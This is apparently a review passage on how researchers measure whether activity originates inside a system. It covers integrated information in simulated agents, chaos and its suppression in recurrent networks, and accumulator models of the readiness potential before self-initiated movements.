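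A network can have a high Φ without any changing activity, because Φ describes what the wiring could do. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that Φ grows with the size of a certain ring of on/off units. A unit's next state in this ring is the exclusive-or of three present states: its own and those of the next two units clockwise. The proof uses the current version of Φ, which adds up contributions from many groups of units and the relations between them. A ring of twenty units, all on, has a Φ above 26 million. But the exclusive-or of three ones is one, so a ring in this state stays there.

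### Agents that catch or avoid falling blocks

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) used α to assess how far simulated agents' movements came from inside them. Blocks fell diagonally across a grid, and an agent at the bottom moved left or right to catch or avoid them, depending on their size. Its network had up to eight on/off units: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Both the wiring and the rule each unit followed evolved through mutation and selection.

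There were three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, agents with two sensors had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.
- In the one-sensor condition, agents had the same task but only the left sensor.
- In the harder task, agents with two sensors had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3.

In each condition, 50 populations of 100 agents evolved for 30,000 generations. Agents succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials in 49 baseline populations and 48 harder-task populations, but in only 11 one-sensor populations. The main one-sensor results come from those 11.

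In one example, the agent's network includes a sensor (S2), hidden units (B, C and D) and two motors (M1 and M2). The agent moves right, with M1 off and M2 on. The analysis finds a cause for each motor's state and another for their joint state.

| Effect | Cause one step earlier | α (bits) | Hidden units in cause | Hidden part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 off | S2 on, D on | 1.415 | 1 of 2 | 0.708 |
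| M2 on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 | 2 of 3 | 0.277 |
| M1 off and M2 on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 | 2 of 3 | 0.277 |

Juel and colleagues calculated the hidden units' share by multiplying each α by the fraction of hidden units in the cause. By this calculation, hidden units account for about 1.26 of 2.25 bits, or 56 per cent. The rule gives every unit in a cause equal credit, even if some matter more than others.

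A wiring diagram would not have shown which elements caused the move. The other sensor, S1, connects to both motors but was not part of any of the three causes. It was among the causes when the same agent made the same move 17 steps later.

Tracing causes back only one step has a serious weakness, because it can give a simple reflex a hidden share of 100 per cent. If a sensor switches on a hidden unit, which then switches on a motor, the hidden unit is the entire direct cause of the movement. Juel and colleagues therefore also traced causes further back. They took all the units in the direct causes, looked for the causes of those units' joint state, and repeated this until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps. In the reflex, the chain reaches the sensor on the second step.

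The two analyses rank the conditions differently. Compared with the baseline, the results were:

| Measure | One sensor | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength, direct causes | higher | lower |
| Hidden share, direct causes | higher | similar |
| Number of units in direct causes | fewer | more |
| Hidden strength, traced back | higher | higher |
| Hidden share, traced back | higher | no higher |
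| Length of causal chain | longer | longer |

Measured by direct hidden strength, agents in the harder task were less internally driven than those in the baseline, but tracing the causes further back reverses that conclusion. Juel and colleagues suggest that direct causes reflect how many things an agent has to take into account at once, while longer causal chains reflect its need for memory. On that reading, agents in the harder task spread each decision over more units and had to remember more.

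The traced results are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Hidden strength is summed over all the steps, so a longer chain tends to have more of it. The one-sensor results also depend on selection, since including only the successful agents changed every traced measure systematically. The 15-step limit can also make the trace miss an outside cause. If a sensor switched on a self-sustaining memory unit 20 steps ago, the trace leads from the unit to its own past at every step and stops before reaching the sensor. Juel and colleagues leave open whether the cause of a cause is itself a cause.

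### Agents that follow a path

Albantakis's path-following agents make it possible to compare α with the other measures. The agents had up to four hidden units and moved along a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest task, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the second, the meanings of two symbols changed from trial to trial, so an agent could do best by working out what each meant and remembering it, which is associative memory. The third task had four symbols with changing meanings. After 50 evolutionary runs per task, 50, 31 and 16 agents respectively could complete all the training paths. These 97 agents also completed two new paths.

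The observational Aₘ, calculated from four successive sensor readings, was close to 0 bits in the easiest task and about 1 bit in the other two. It varied little among agents on the same task. The 1 bit probably reflects which symbol means left in the current trial, and it might disappear if the calculation included enough past readings, as it does for the feedforward chain. Four symbols could give more than 1 bit, but none of the 16 successful agents used both of the sensors needed to tell all four apart, and two used neither and relied on other strategies.

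So the observational measure mostly reflected what the task demanded. Âₘ, the interventional version, was also higher in the two memory tasks, but it varied considerably among agents on the same task. The two versions correlated at 0.70. Agents that behave equally well can respond differently in states they never enter, and only the interventional version includes those responses. It is less clear that those responses matter for autonomy. Selection acted on what the agents did in the states they entered, so some of their responses in other states may be accidents of evolution that never affected their behaviour.

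Albantakis also calculated the hidden units' share of the direct causes of action, this time dividing the credit by Shapley values. A unit's Shapley value is the amount it adds to α when units are added to the cause one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The hidden units' share varied widely within each task and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. For example, one agent from the easiest task had a high hidden share, a low Âₘ and a Φ of zero, while another had a low hidden share and an intermediate Âₘ.

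This is the study's best evidence that determining one's own states and determining one's own actions are separate properties. The evidence would be stronger if the hidden share also counted indirect causes. Because it counts only direct ones, a hidden unit that merely relays a sensor's signal raises the share, and such relays could explain some of the variation.

The study cannot show that recurrence is necessary for any of this. Agents with loops between hidden units and agents without them both succeeded at all three tasks. All 97 agents also had at least one hidden unit connected to itself, so all of them are recurrent networks, including those whose connections between units Albantakis calls feedforward. Agents with no loop between units have a Φ of zero, even though a single self-connected unit can keep activity going after its input has ended.

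### Complexity after a disturbance

Albantakis also used Lempel–Ziv complexity to measure how varied the agents' activity was. This method represents the activity as a string of zeros and ones, counts the distinct "words" in it, and divides by the count for shuffled versions of the same string. Irregular patterns score higher than repeating ones.

The result depended on whether the agents were performing their task. When Albantakis instead set each network to every possible state, held its sensors fixed and let it run, the order of the three tasks reversed, and the two-symbol memory task ranked highest. Agents from the memory tasks also took longer to settle down.

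Albantakis concludes that the environment accounts for almost all the complexity in the easiest task, while agents from the memory tasks are capable of more complex activity than they use while following a path. Holding the sensors fixed supports this, because a constant input cannot supply a varying pattern. But an agent could return to rest in a long, irregular way and then do nothing further until its input changes. Here too, the starting states include ones that never occur in the task.

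### How the choice of interventions changes the result

Comolatti and Hoel distinguish three ways to choose the starting states: giving every state equal weight, using the states that the system visits in the long run, and using only states close to the present one. The choice can change the result even when the wiring stays the same. For the OR/AND pair at rest in 10, equal weights give 1.5 bits and the visited states give 0 bits. If the experimenter changes at most one unit, the starting states are 10, 00 and 11, each of which leads to itself, and the result is 1.58 bits.

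Albantakis and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that the causes of an event shouldn't depend on how likely its circumstances were. If two inputs to an OR gate are both on, they contribute equally, even if one is on far more often. This is a good argument when the question is how a mechanism works.

Weighting all interventions equally is less convincing when the question is how much an agent governs itself in its environment. The path-following agents have one sensor that turns on when the agent is on the path and another that turns on when it is off the path. With equal weights, both sensors are on in a quarter of the interventions and both are off in another quarter, so half the inputs describe impossible situations. Comolatti and Hoel illustrate the problem with a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. If every conceivable intervention counts equally, the Queen of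 England caused the death just as much as the friend did, since she could have watered it too. Comolatti and Hoel consider equal weights reasonable once a model includes only relevant possibilities, and they found that the dozen or so causal measures they compared behaved quite similarly under all three options.

### From a dozen units to larger networks

These experiments are early work on very small systems. A network of eight on/off units has 256 states, and one with 32 units has more than four billion. The analysis needs the transition probabilities for every state, including those nobody has observed, and must compare many ways of grouping and dividing the units. *PyPhi* (2017), the software that calculates Φ and α, handles networks of on/off units, and *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019) notes that the computation required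 grows exponentially with the number of units.

For brains, researchers use substitutes for Φ. *Measuring Integrated Information* compares several that use spontaneous activity, which makes them practical but means they involve no interventions. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) partly keeps the interventions by using only trials in which the experimenters stimulated the cells, and it calculates a related measure for pairs of electrodes. Another substitute, the perturbational complexity index, measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that such results are equally compatible with weaker theories. It also stresses that nobody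 has calculated Φ for any real physical system and that the substitutes are not approximations of it.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found that Φ-type measures are fragile even where they can be calculated exactly. They calculated φ, the integrated information of the system as a whole, in networks of four and five noisy units. If one unit of a four-unit network went unrecorded, the data could be compatible with any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, however long the recording. In a five-unit network with two unrecorded units, setting one of them just once distinguished cases that no recording could. Even with full access, φ can jump when the wiring hardly changes, because a different division of the network becomes the least damaging one. In one network, making one unit less reliable by an arbitrarily small amount lowered φ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits.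 A search through 400 random networks found 849 such jumps.

He and colleagues also intervened on much larger systems, but for a narrower purpose, which was to find the smallest set of components that carries a given piece of information. They replaced the activity of some components with the activity those components produce for a different input, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Thirty recurrent networks that had all learned a task perfectly differed in how many hidden units carried the relevant information. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they used the method to confirm 220 of 223 claims about such sets. Because the substituted activity comes from real inputs, experimenters don't have to work through every possible state or feed the network contradictory sensor readings. None of the claims was about autonomy, but the same method could be used to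 test whether an agent's memory or its current input determines what it does next.

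## Activity that continues without input: attractors, chaos and slow fluctuations

The simplest intervention on a network is to switch off its input, or hold the input constant, and observe the activity. Some researchers take activity that persists without input, or keeps varying under constant input, as a sign that the network generates it.

The self-connected tanh unit described earlier shows what this test can detect. With g, the gain, as the strength of its connection to itself, its rule is

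x(t+1) = tanh(g x(t) + u)

Without input, the activity dies out if g is below 1, while with g = 2 it settles near 0.96 or −0.96.

Suppose the unit is at 0.96 and receives a constant opposing input u. If u = −0.5, its activity falls to 0.80 and returns to 0.96 when the input ends. If u = −0.6, its activity keeps falling and drops below zero at the twelfth step. If the input ends then, the activity settles at −0.96, but if the input ends one step earlier, the activity returns to 0.96.

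For g = 2, the upper attractor disappears when the opposing input reaches about 0.53. At that point the slope of the tanh curve, g(1 − x²), equals 1, so x = 0.71 and the input is artanh(0.71) − 2 × 0.71 = −0.53. For g = 3, the required input rises to 1.30. Whether the unit can maintain its own state therefore depends on the strength of its input as well as on its wiring.

### When the input history determines the state

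If the constant input is stronger than this limit, the unit ends up in the same state wherever it started. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues define the echo index as the number of stable responses to a given input sequence (*The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, 2020). For the unit with g = 2, the echo index is 2 under weak input and 1 under a constant input above 0.53. They proved that a network with several stable resting states has at least as many stable responses as stable resting states when the input is weak enough. They also proved that a strong enough input leaves only one stable response, provided the input strongly affects every unit.

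An echo index of 1 is almost the same as the echo-state property. A network has this property if its state eventually depends only on the input it has received and not on where it started. Obst and Boedecker (2013), in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare such a network to water that ripples when a drop falls in and then slowly becomes still.

Activity in a network with the echo-state property can be complicated and can outlast the input for a while, but anyone with a complete record of the input could work out the state. If the echo index is 2, they would also need to know where the network started. This dependence on the starting state can be useful. Ceni and colleagues give the example of adding a series of numbers modulo N, where the same later numbers must lead to N different answers depending on the first one. But the network may not have produced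 its starting state itself, because an earlier and stronger input may have set it.

### Chaos and its suppression by input

The single unit can only settle down, but a large network can stay active without settling. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of N units that follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Hᵢ

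Here Hᵢ is the input to unit i, and φ is a curve that flattens at both ends, like tanh. The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ are random, with mean zero and variance g²/N. Without input, the activity of a very large network of this kind decays to zero if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1.

Chaotic activity is irregular even though fixed rules determine it completely. If two copies of a chaotic network start in almost the same state, the difference between them grows until their activity is unrelated. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate of this growth, so a tiny difference d becomes about d·e^(λt) after time t. The conditional Lyapunov exponent is the same quantity for two copies that receive identical input. Small differences between these copies grow if it is positive and die away if it is negative.

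A negative exponent does not guarantee the echo-state property. When the unit with g = 2 is at 0.96 or −0.96, each step shrinks a small difference to 17 per cent of its size, so λ = ln 0.17, or about −1.8. But two copies of the unit that start on opposite sides of zero will stay apart forever. Takasu and Aoyagi (2024) point out this exception in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, although in their simulations the echo-state property held whenever the exponent was negative.

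Rajan and colleagues simulated 1,000 units with g = 1.5 and gave each unit a 4 Hz sine wave with its own random timing. With an input amplitude of 0.04, the units oscillated at 4 Hz but also fluctuated chaotically. With an amplitude of 0.2, the chaos vanished and the activity was periodic. That amplitude removed the chaos only for input frequencies between about 3 and 7 Hz, while at 20 Hz it took an amplitude of 0.44.

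The size of the oscillation rose steadily with the input and did not clearly mark this transition. Only the remaining variability showed that the chaos had gone, so an experimenter who averaged the responses over many trials would miss the change.

Input suppresses chaos by pushing units toward the flatter parts of φ, where a small difference in what a unit receives has little effect on its output. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports the same effect with g = 3, where the chaotic part of the activity shrinks steadily as the input gets stronger and vanishes at a critical strength. Rajan and colleagues found that when g is only slightly above 1, input weaker than the network's internal feedback can still remove the chaos.

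This is a serious problem for the signature, because a network that is chaotic at rest may follow its input completely during a task. We therefore cannot infer from a resting recording what drives the network during a task.

### Input that reaches only some of the units

Rajan and colleagues gave input to every unit, which is unrealistic for brains. Takasu and Aoyagi asked what happens if only a fraction p of the units receive it. They derived a formula for the conditional Lyapunov exponent in very large networks and checked it with simulations of 1,000 units, using random noise as the input.

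With g = 3 and p = 0.6, the exponent fell below zero when the input's standard deviation reached about 20. With p = 0.4, it stayed positive at every strength they plotted. Their formula shows that when p is below a critical fraction, no input, however strong, suppresses the chaos. This fraction is about 0.44 for g = 3 but only 0.074 for g = 1.5. It depends only on how chaotic the network is without input, so a network with fewer connections but equally strong chaos has the same critical fraction.

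The reason is that very strong input holds the driven units at their output limits, where they no longer pass on small differences. The input reaches the other units only through the driven units, whose output is limited however strong the input is. If there are enough of these other units, they keep the chaos going among themselves.

The result assumes that the input is rarely zero, and Takasu and Aoyagi note that specially designed signals can sometimes stabilise a chaotic network. For ordinary input, the result means that two networks with the same internal wiring can differ in whether they follow their input only because it reaches 60 per cent of the units in one and 40 per cent in the other. Resistance to strong input is therefore an imperfect measure of the strength of a network's internal dynamics.

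Input can also redirect self-sustained activity without suppressing it. Gros and Kaczor (2009), in *Semantic learning in autonomously active recurrent neural networks*, built a network in which groups of units take turns being active. An active group gradually uses up a reserve, becomes unstable and gives way to another group, so the sequence never stops. Moderate input has no effect while a group is firmly active, but can determine which group comes next if it arrives during a transition. In a simulation with seven units, one input left the sequence unchanged and a later one redirected it. They also note that the sequence has no meaning if the network has never been connected to sensory input, because nothing links its groups of units to anything outside.

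### Slow fluctuations during free recall

Activity in the human brain fluctuates over many seconds even at rest, although individual neurons respond within milliseconds. In *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall*, Yellin, Siegel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple random network could account for these fluctuations and their increase when people recall things freely. Researchers have used similar models to explain the slow build-up of brain activity before voluntary movements.

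The recordings came from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy. Five rested with their eyes closed. Another twelve looked at 14 pictures of famous faces and places, counted backwards for 40 seconds and then had two and a half minutes per category to describe the pictures they remembered. In these twelve, the slow fluctuations were stronger during recall than at rest.

The model has 240 randomly connected units, and random noise drives it. A parameter G, which combines the gain with the number and strength of the connections, determines how long a disturbance lasts. The time constant is 20 milliseconds for an unconnected unit and 20/(1 − G) milliseconds for activity shared across the network. At G = 0.95 the shared time constant is 400 milliseconds, and raising G by 1 per cent lengthens it to about 490. At G = 1, the critical point, disturbances no longer die away. This lengthening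 near a transition is called critical slowing down.

Yellin and colleagues first used the resting recordings to set G at about 0.94 to 0.95. They could then reproduce the change during recall either by raising the gain by 1 per cent or by adding a small constant input. Over eight random networks, the version with added input closely matched the strength of the recorded fluctuations across frequencies from 0.05 to 10 Hz (R² = 0.95).

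This good fit shows that a random network near a transition can produce such fluctuations, but it is weaker evidence that the cortex works this way. Yellin and colleagues adjusted several settings to match the recordings, and they mention other possible explanations that do not need recurrent connections, such as slow currents at synapses. The fit also does not settle whether recall involves a change inside the network or extra input from elsewhere, because both versions of the model gave similar results.

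It is also uncertain whether the fluctuations are self-originated. Below the critical point, they would stop without the noise. When Yellin and colleagues cut the slow part of the noise to a tenth of its power, the pattern of slow fluctuations hardly changed, which suggests that the network's connections make them slow. But the researchers do not know where the noise comes from. It could arise inside the cortical neurons, for example from their ion channels, or arrive as signals from deeper parts of the brain.

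### A network trained to be as variable as possible

In *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2024) built the source of their network's random input, so they know exactly where it comes from. They started with a random network of 100 units and g = 5, which is chaotic without input, and added a controller that injects currents into it. At each step, the controller selects one of 256 combinations of eight positive or negative signals, which then spread to all 100 units.

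The controller's only training goal was to keep its present and future choices as random as possible. The controller can do nothing more once the network enters certain terminal states, so it must avoid them to keep making random choices. The recurrent connections stay fixed throughout.

In one experiment, a state was terminal if the network's total activity exceeded an energy limit. The chaotic network exceeded this limit by itself, but with the trained controller it stayed within the limit for the full 1,000 steps. The controller used all eight dimensions of its signals when the energy was well below the limit and about seven when the energy was close to it. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote trained another controller with a reward for each step survived and made 30 per cent of its choices random. This controller kept the network within the limit for about as long, but mostly by injecting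 inhibitory currents that kept the network quiet.

In another experiment, two of the units had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. Under the variability-seeking controller, their activity filled the permitted square while the other units varied much more widely. The reward-seeking controller did equally well only after its random choices had almost stopped, and the two units then stayed along one side of the square.

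These results show that high variability need not harm performance, at least when performance means staying out of forbidden states. When Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote added ordinary rewards to the variability-seeking controller, its variability fell considerably.

The comparison with the uncontrolled network matters most for the signature. That network passes the test of continuing without input, but it exceeds the energy limit. The successful network depends on random currents from a controller, which count as outside input unless the system is defined to include the controller as well as the 100 units. We don't know how much of the variability is still the network's own chaos, because Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote left that for future work. One could find out by replaying the same currents to two copies of the network with slightly different starting states.

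### Clocks, seizures and random numbers

A pendulum clock passes the test. Its mechanism gives the pendulum a small push on each swing, so the swing returns to its usual size after a disturbance and continues until the clock runs down. The falling weight or spring supplies energy but not the rhythm, which originates in the clock. The clock is therefore a counterexample only if we treat the signature as evidence of agency.

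A seizure is a more troubling case because its activity can sustain itself in a brain, yet the person does not control it. In the model of free recall, activity grows to its maximum if G exceeds 1. Yellin and colleagues did not simulate seizures, but they speculate that long recall tasks might trigger them in highly susceptible people by bringing the brain closer to the critical point. If so, the same change that helps a person recall freely could cause a seizure if taken further, so being closer to the critical point cannot mean having more agency.

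A noise generator, such as an electronic component whose voltage varies because of heat, also stays active without a signal. A pseudo-random number generator looks similar from outside but follows a fixed rule. One such rule multiplies a number from 0 to 15 by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, this gives 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and so on, through all sixteen numbers before repeating. The generator's present state always determines the next one, so A* is 4 bits, the highest possible value for a system with sixteen states.

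Running each system twice without input shows how they differ:

| System | Two runs from the same state | Two runs from slightly different states |
|---|---|---|
| Unit with g = 2 | identical | converge, unless they start on opposite sides of zero |
| Pendulum clock | almost identical | same rhythm, slightly shifted in time |
| Noise generator | different | different |
| Pseudo-random generator | identical | usually very different |
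| Chaotic network | identical | drift apart until unrelated |

The comparison separates noise from fixed rules, but it doesn't separate a chaotic network from a good pseudo-random generator.

### Telling noise from deterministic dynamics

Experimenters can't return a brain to exactly the same state, so they need other ways to tell noise from chaos. How the activity looks is a poor guide. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow fixed rules but fire as irregularly as if each spike were random. The firing stayed this irregular when the network was sustaining its own activity and its input supplied no noise.

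In theory, entropy can distinguish chaos from noise. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) defines chaos as producing a finite amount of new information per unit of time, however finely one measures it, while for continuous noise the amount grows without limit as the measurements become finer. In practice, recordings are too short and too coarse to test this at arbitrarily fine resolution. Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues, in *Chaos or Noise*, therefore propose describing a signal as deterministic or random only at a particular resolution. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* argues that the distinction makes sense only in special cases, such as systems with very few variables. A chaotic network of 1,000 units has far more variables than that.

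Standard tests for chaos can also mislead. The 0–1 test gives a value near 0 for regular activity and near 1 for chaos, but *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* warns that it also classifies noise as chaotic. The paper's procedure therefore first checks whether the data are mainly random by comparing them with surrogates. These are artificial data that typically have the same power spectrum (the strength of the activity at each frequency) but no nonlinear structure. A difference from the surrogates is not enough to establish chaos, because a system can be nonlinear without being chaotic, as *Temporal variations in the pattern of breathing* points out. Chaos would not establish autonomy either, since *A Low-Complexity 4D Discrete Chaotic System for Secure Image Encryption* reports values close to 1 for a small set of equations designed to encrypt images.

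The power spectrum can also help distinguish chaos from noise-driven activity. In the networks that Rajan and colleagues studied, the power of chaotic activity falls exponentially at high frequencies, while in a non-chaotic network driven by white noise it falls more slowly, as a power law. The recordings that Yellin and colleagues used follow a power law. This fits their noise-driven model better than this kind of chaos, although noise in the recording equipment could hide an exponential fall.

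Measuring the input more carefully can remove some of the apparent noise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons that respond to touch while mice moved their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a whisker touching something. Once the researchers took the touches into account, the number of spikes varied less than it would if the neurons fired at random, and often as little as is theoretically possible. Without a record of the touches, much of this activity could have been mistaken for spontaneous firing.

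The closest equivalent in a living brain to comparing two runs is to add a small disturbance and follow its effects. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* does this in awake, resting mice, using light to make a single neuron fire while recording many neurons around it. The extra spikes quickly spread to a wide area, and the responses still indicated which neuron had fired, despite large ongoing fluctuations. This shows that the cortex is sensitive to small disturbances, but it doesn't establish chaos. Chaos would also require the differences to keep growing, and a network just below its critical point can spread a disturbance widely before it dies away.

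## Slow build-up of neural activity before self-initiated actions

An experimenter can wait for a movement that no stimulus triggers and examine the brain activity that led up to it, rather than disturbing the brain and following the effects. In the standard experiment, people press a button whenever they feel like it while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Kornhuber and Deecke reported in 1965 that a slow negative voltage, called the readiness potential, builds up before such movements. It starts about two seconds before the movement and is strongest over the middle of the frontal lobes.

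The potential is hard to see in a single trial because unrelated brain activity hides it. Researchers therefore align many recordings to the moment of movement and average the activity that precedes it, which tends to cancel out the unrelated activity. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* cites findings of a negative voltage before about two thirds of voluntary presses and a positive voltage before the other third.

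For decades, most researchers assumed that preparation for a movement began when the readiness potential did. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a rotating clock and note when they first became aware of wanting to move. In such experiments, people usually report becoming aware about 200 milliseconds before the movement, long after the potential has begun. The traditional interpretation is that the brain has already decided to move when the potential starts, and awareness comes later (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023, *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*). Under this interpretation, the build-up is a record of the brain originating an action.

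### How averaging can produce a ramp

Suppose that some brain activity x follows the rule

x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) + a random term

and that a movement occurs when x reaches a threshold. The random terms are independent of one another and average zero. Nothing in the rule plans a rise.

We can then average x over many threshold crossings, at each number of steps before the crossing. Under this rule, the correlation between two values k steps apart is 0.99ᵏ. If the random terms follow a normal distribution and the process has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters, the expected value k steps before a point where x equals the threshold is 0.99ᵏ times the threshold.

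| Steps before the crossing | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, per cent of threshold | 2 | 13 | 37 | 61 | 100 |

The average climbs smoothly because a slow signal rarely jumps to a high value, so the signal was probably already fairly high shortly before it crossed the threshold. Peaks that fall short of the threshold rise in much the same way, but the average leaves them out because they produce no movement.

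This calculation doesn't require the crossing to be the first one. Adding that requirement excludes runs that had recently been above the threshold, which lowers the earlier averages and makes the final rise steeper. The same calculation also applies after the crossing. If nothing resets the process, its expected value 100 steps later is again 37 per cent, so the average rises and falls symmetrically around the crossing, and the "preparation" is the rising half.

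### The stochastic accumulator

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential arises in roughly this way. They adapted a model of perceptual decisions, in which sensory evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the person commits to a choice. Their version, the stochastic accumulator, is

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of a time step and ξ is a new random number at each step. The constant c sets the size of the noise, k is a leak that pulls x back towards zero, and I is a constant push called the imperative. The imperative represents the demand of the task, since participants know they are supposed to move at some point.

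With time in seconds, the published values are I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would level off at I/k = 0.22, or 74 per cent of the threshold, and no movement would occur. Noise makes x vary around that level with a standard deviation of 0.1, so x can easily reach the threshold. The leak removes 1 per cent of x every 20 milliseconds, so the model behaves like the example above with 20-millisecond steps and a constant push. At that rate, 100 steps take two seconds, about as long as the readiness potential lasts.

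The model reproduces the shape of the potential and the distribution of times people wait before moving. It also fits another result from the 2012 study, in which people had to respond to a click that interrupted their wait. They responded faster if their EEG was more negative when the click came, as if they were already closer to the threshold.

Bogler and colleagues show that the model is driven by the imperative as well as by noise, although many summaries describe it as driven by noise alone. With the imperative set to zero and the threshold lowered, the average still has the shape of a readiness potential, but the waiting times no longer match those of real participants. They also dispute that the model is a two-stage process, in which the imperative first brings x close to the threshold and noise then carries it over. In their simulations, x took about five seconds to approach its plateau,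 and by then it had crossed the threshold in 52.7 per cent of trials.

They also added up what each term had contributed by the time of the crossing. The imperative had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise 0, so they conclude that the imperative dominates. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random terms that average zero also sum to zero on average at the crossing, however large they are, provided the expected wait is finite. The noise could determine the timing of every movement and its average contribution would still be zero. In this model, the noise accounts for all the variation in waiting times, because the imperative is the same on every trial.

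The balance between the two terms differs in a later version. Noise in the brain is correlated from one moment to the next, so Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, used slowly fluctuating noise in the accumulator. A network close to a phase transition, like the one Yellin and colleagues modelled, could be a source of such noise. Bogler and colleagues point out that the imperative in this version is strong enough to bring x to the threshold without noise. With their figures (I = 0.1, k = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256), x would then cross after 2.3 seconds on every trial, so the noise only makes the action earlier or later.

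### Networks that produce the ramp

The accumulator is a single equation and doesn't specify how neurons could implement it. In 2024, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz published an extension of the accumulator to a network of spiking neurons, which they cite in *Probing for intentions* (2025). The network contains clusters of neurons that compete, so one cluster tends to become more active while the others become less active. Slow synapses make these changes gradual. The network's spontaneous fluctuations produced ramps in activity, both in single neurons and in the population, that began about two seconds before activity reached a threshold.

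The model also predicts something that the single equation cannot. Neurons that ramp together belong to the same cluster, so their firing should already be correlated before the ramp begins. The researchers found this correlation in recordings of single neurons from the human medial frontal cortex. This supports the model more strongly than a good fit to an average would, because the prediction concerns the period before there is a ramp to fit. But the finding does not confirm the whole mechanism, since neurons that share an unrecorded input would also fire together before the ramp and then ramp together.

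Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, used a larger model with six frontal and temporal areas. They trained it to form circuits linking perception and action, then reset its activity and waited for one of these circuits to ignite, with white noise as the only input. In eight of ten repetitions with selected parameter values, the distribution of waiting times was statistically indistinguishable from that of humans. Activity also rose and fell in some circuits without igniting them, as expected if ramps can occur without a commitment to act.

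### Was the decision early or late?

The early-decision reading holds that the brain is committed to moving by the time the ramp begins, while the late-decision reading holds that it commits only when activity reaches the threshold, shortly before the movement. The accumulator model supports the late-decision reading only if nothing earlier has determined the noise.

Bogler and colleagues make this point by distinguishing "objectively random" noise from "epistemically random" noise, which looks random only because we do not know its causes. If the pseudo-random generator described earlier supplied the accumulator's noise, the waiting times and the average ramp would look the same, but the generator's starting number would determine the moment of movement from the outset. The noise term could also stand for unrecorded signals from elsewhere in the brain, including ones that carry a plan. Nobody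 has measured the fluctuations directly, and researchers infer them by fitting averages.

To show that an early decision can also explain the data, Bogler and colleagues simulated a linear ballistic accumulator. This model draws a starting level and a slope at random when the trial begins, and activity then rises in a straight line to the threshold. If the threshold is 6,000, a trial that starts at 2,000 and rises by 1 per millisecond will end in a movement after four seconds. The model produced realistic waiting times and fit the readiness potential well, and it also predicts the faster responses to clicks. Gavenas and colleagues note that its average activity would rise in a straight line unless the rise starts after a delay, so they added a 2.5-second delay to their version. They also changed the distribution of slopes, because the original sometimes produced very shallow or even negative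 slopes.

Some animal experiments suggest that the decision is made early. In a study by Murakami and colleagues that Bogler and colleagues discuss, rats could wait for a signal that brought a large water reward or give up and take a small one. The activity of some motor cortex neurons predicted how long a rat would wait, but mostly around the start of the trial or before it. We would not expect this if an accumulator gathered noise throughout the wait. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, activity across the cortex predicted lever pulls three to five seconds ahead.

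How much such a prediction proves depends on what researchers compare the pre-movement activity with. In the example with the factor of 0.99, the average is 61 per cent of the threshold 50 steps before a crossing and close to zero much earlier. A computer program could learn to tell these two periods apart even though nothing had been planned. A fair test would compare the pre-movement activity with activity during equally long waits that did not end in a movement.

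The potential also seems to carry information about the action, which pure noise would not. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, had 36 people press a button in three conditions that differed in how predictable the sensory result was. They conclude that the potential reflects what people expect the press to produce. But an expected outcome could also change the strength of the imperative, in which case the final commitment could still come late.

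### Comparing self-initiated and instructed actions

In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of preparation in the variability of the EEG as well as its average. Participants watched randomly moving dots and waited for them all to move left or right. A correct response earned 2 pence, but the wait could last from 2 to 60 seconds. Participants could skip the wait by pressing both keys, which earned only 1 penny. The session lasted an hour regardless, so skipping long waits made sense.

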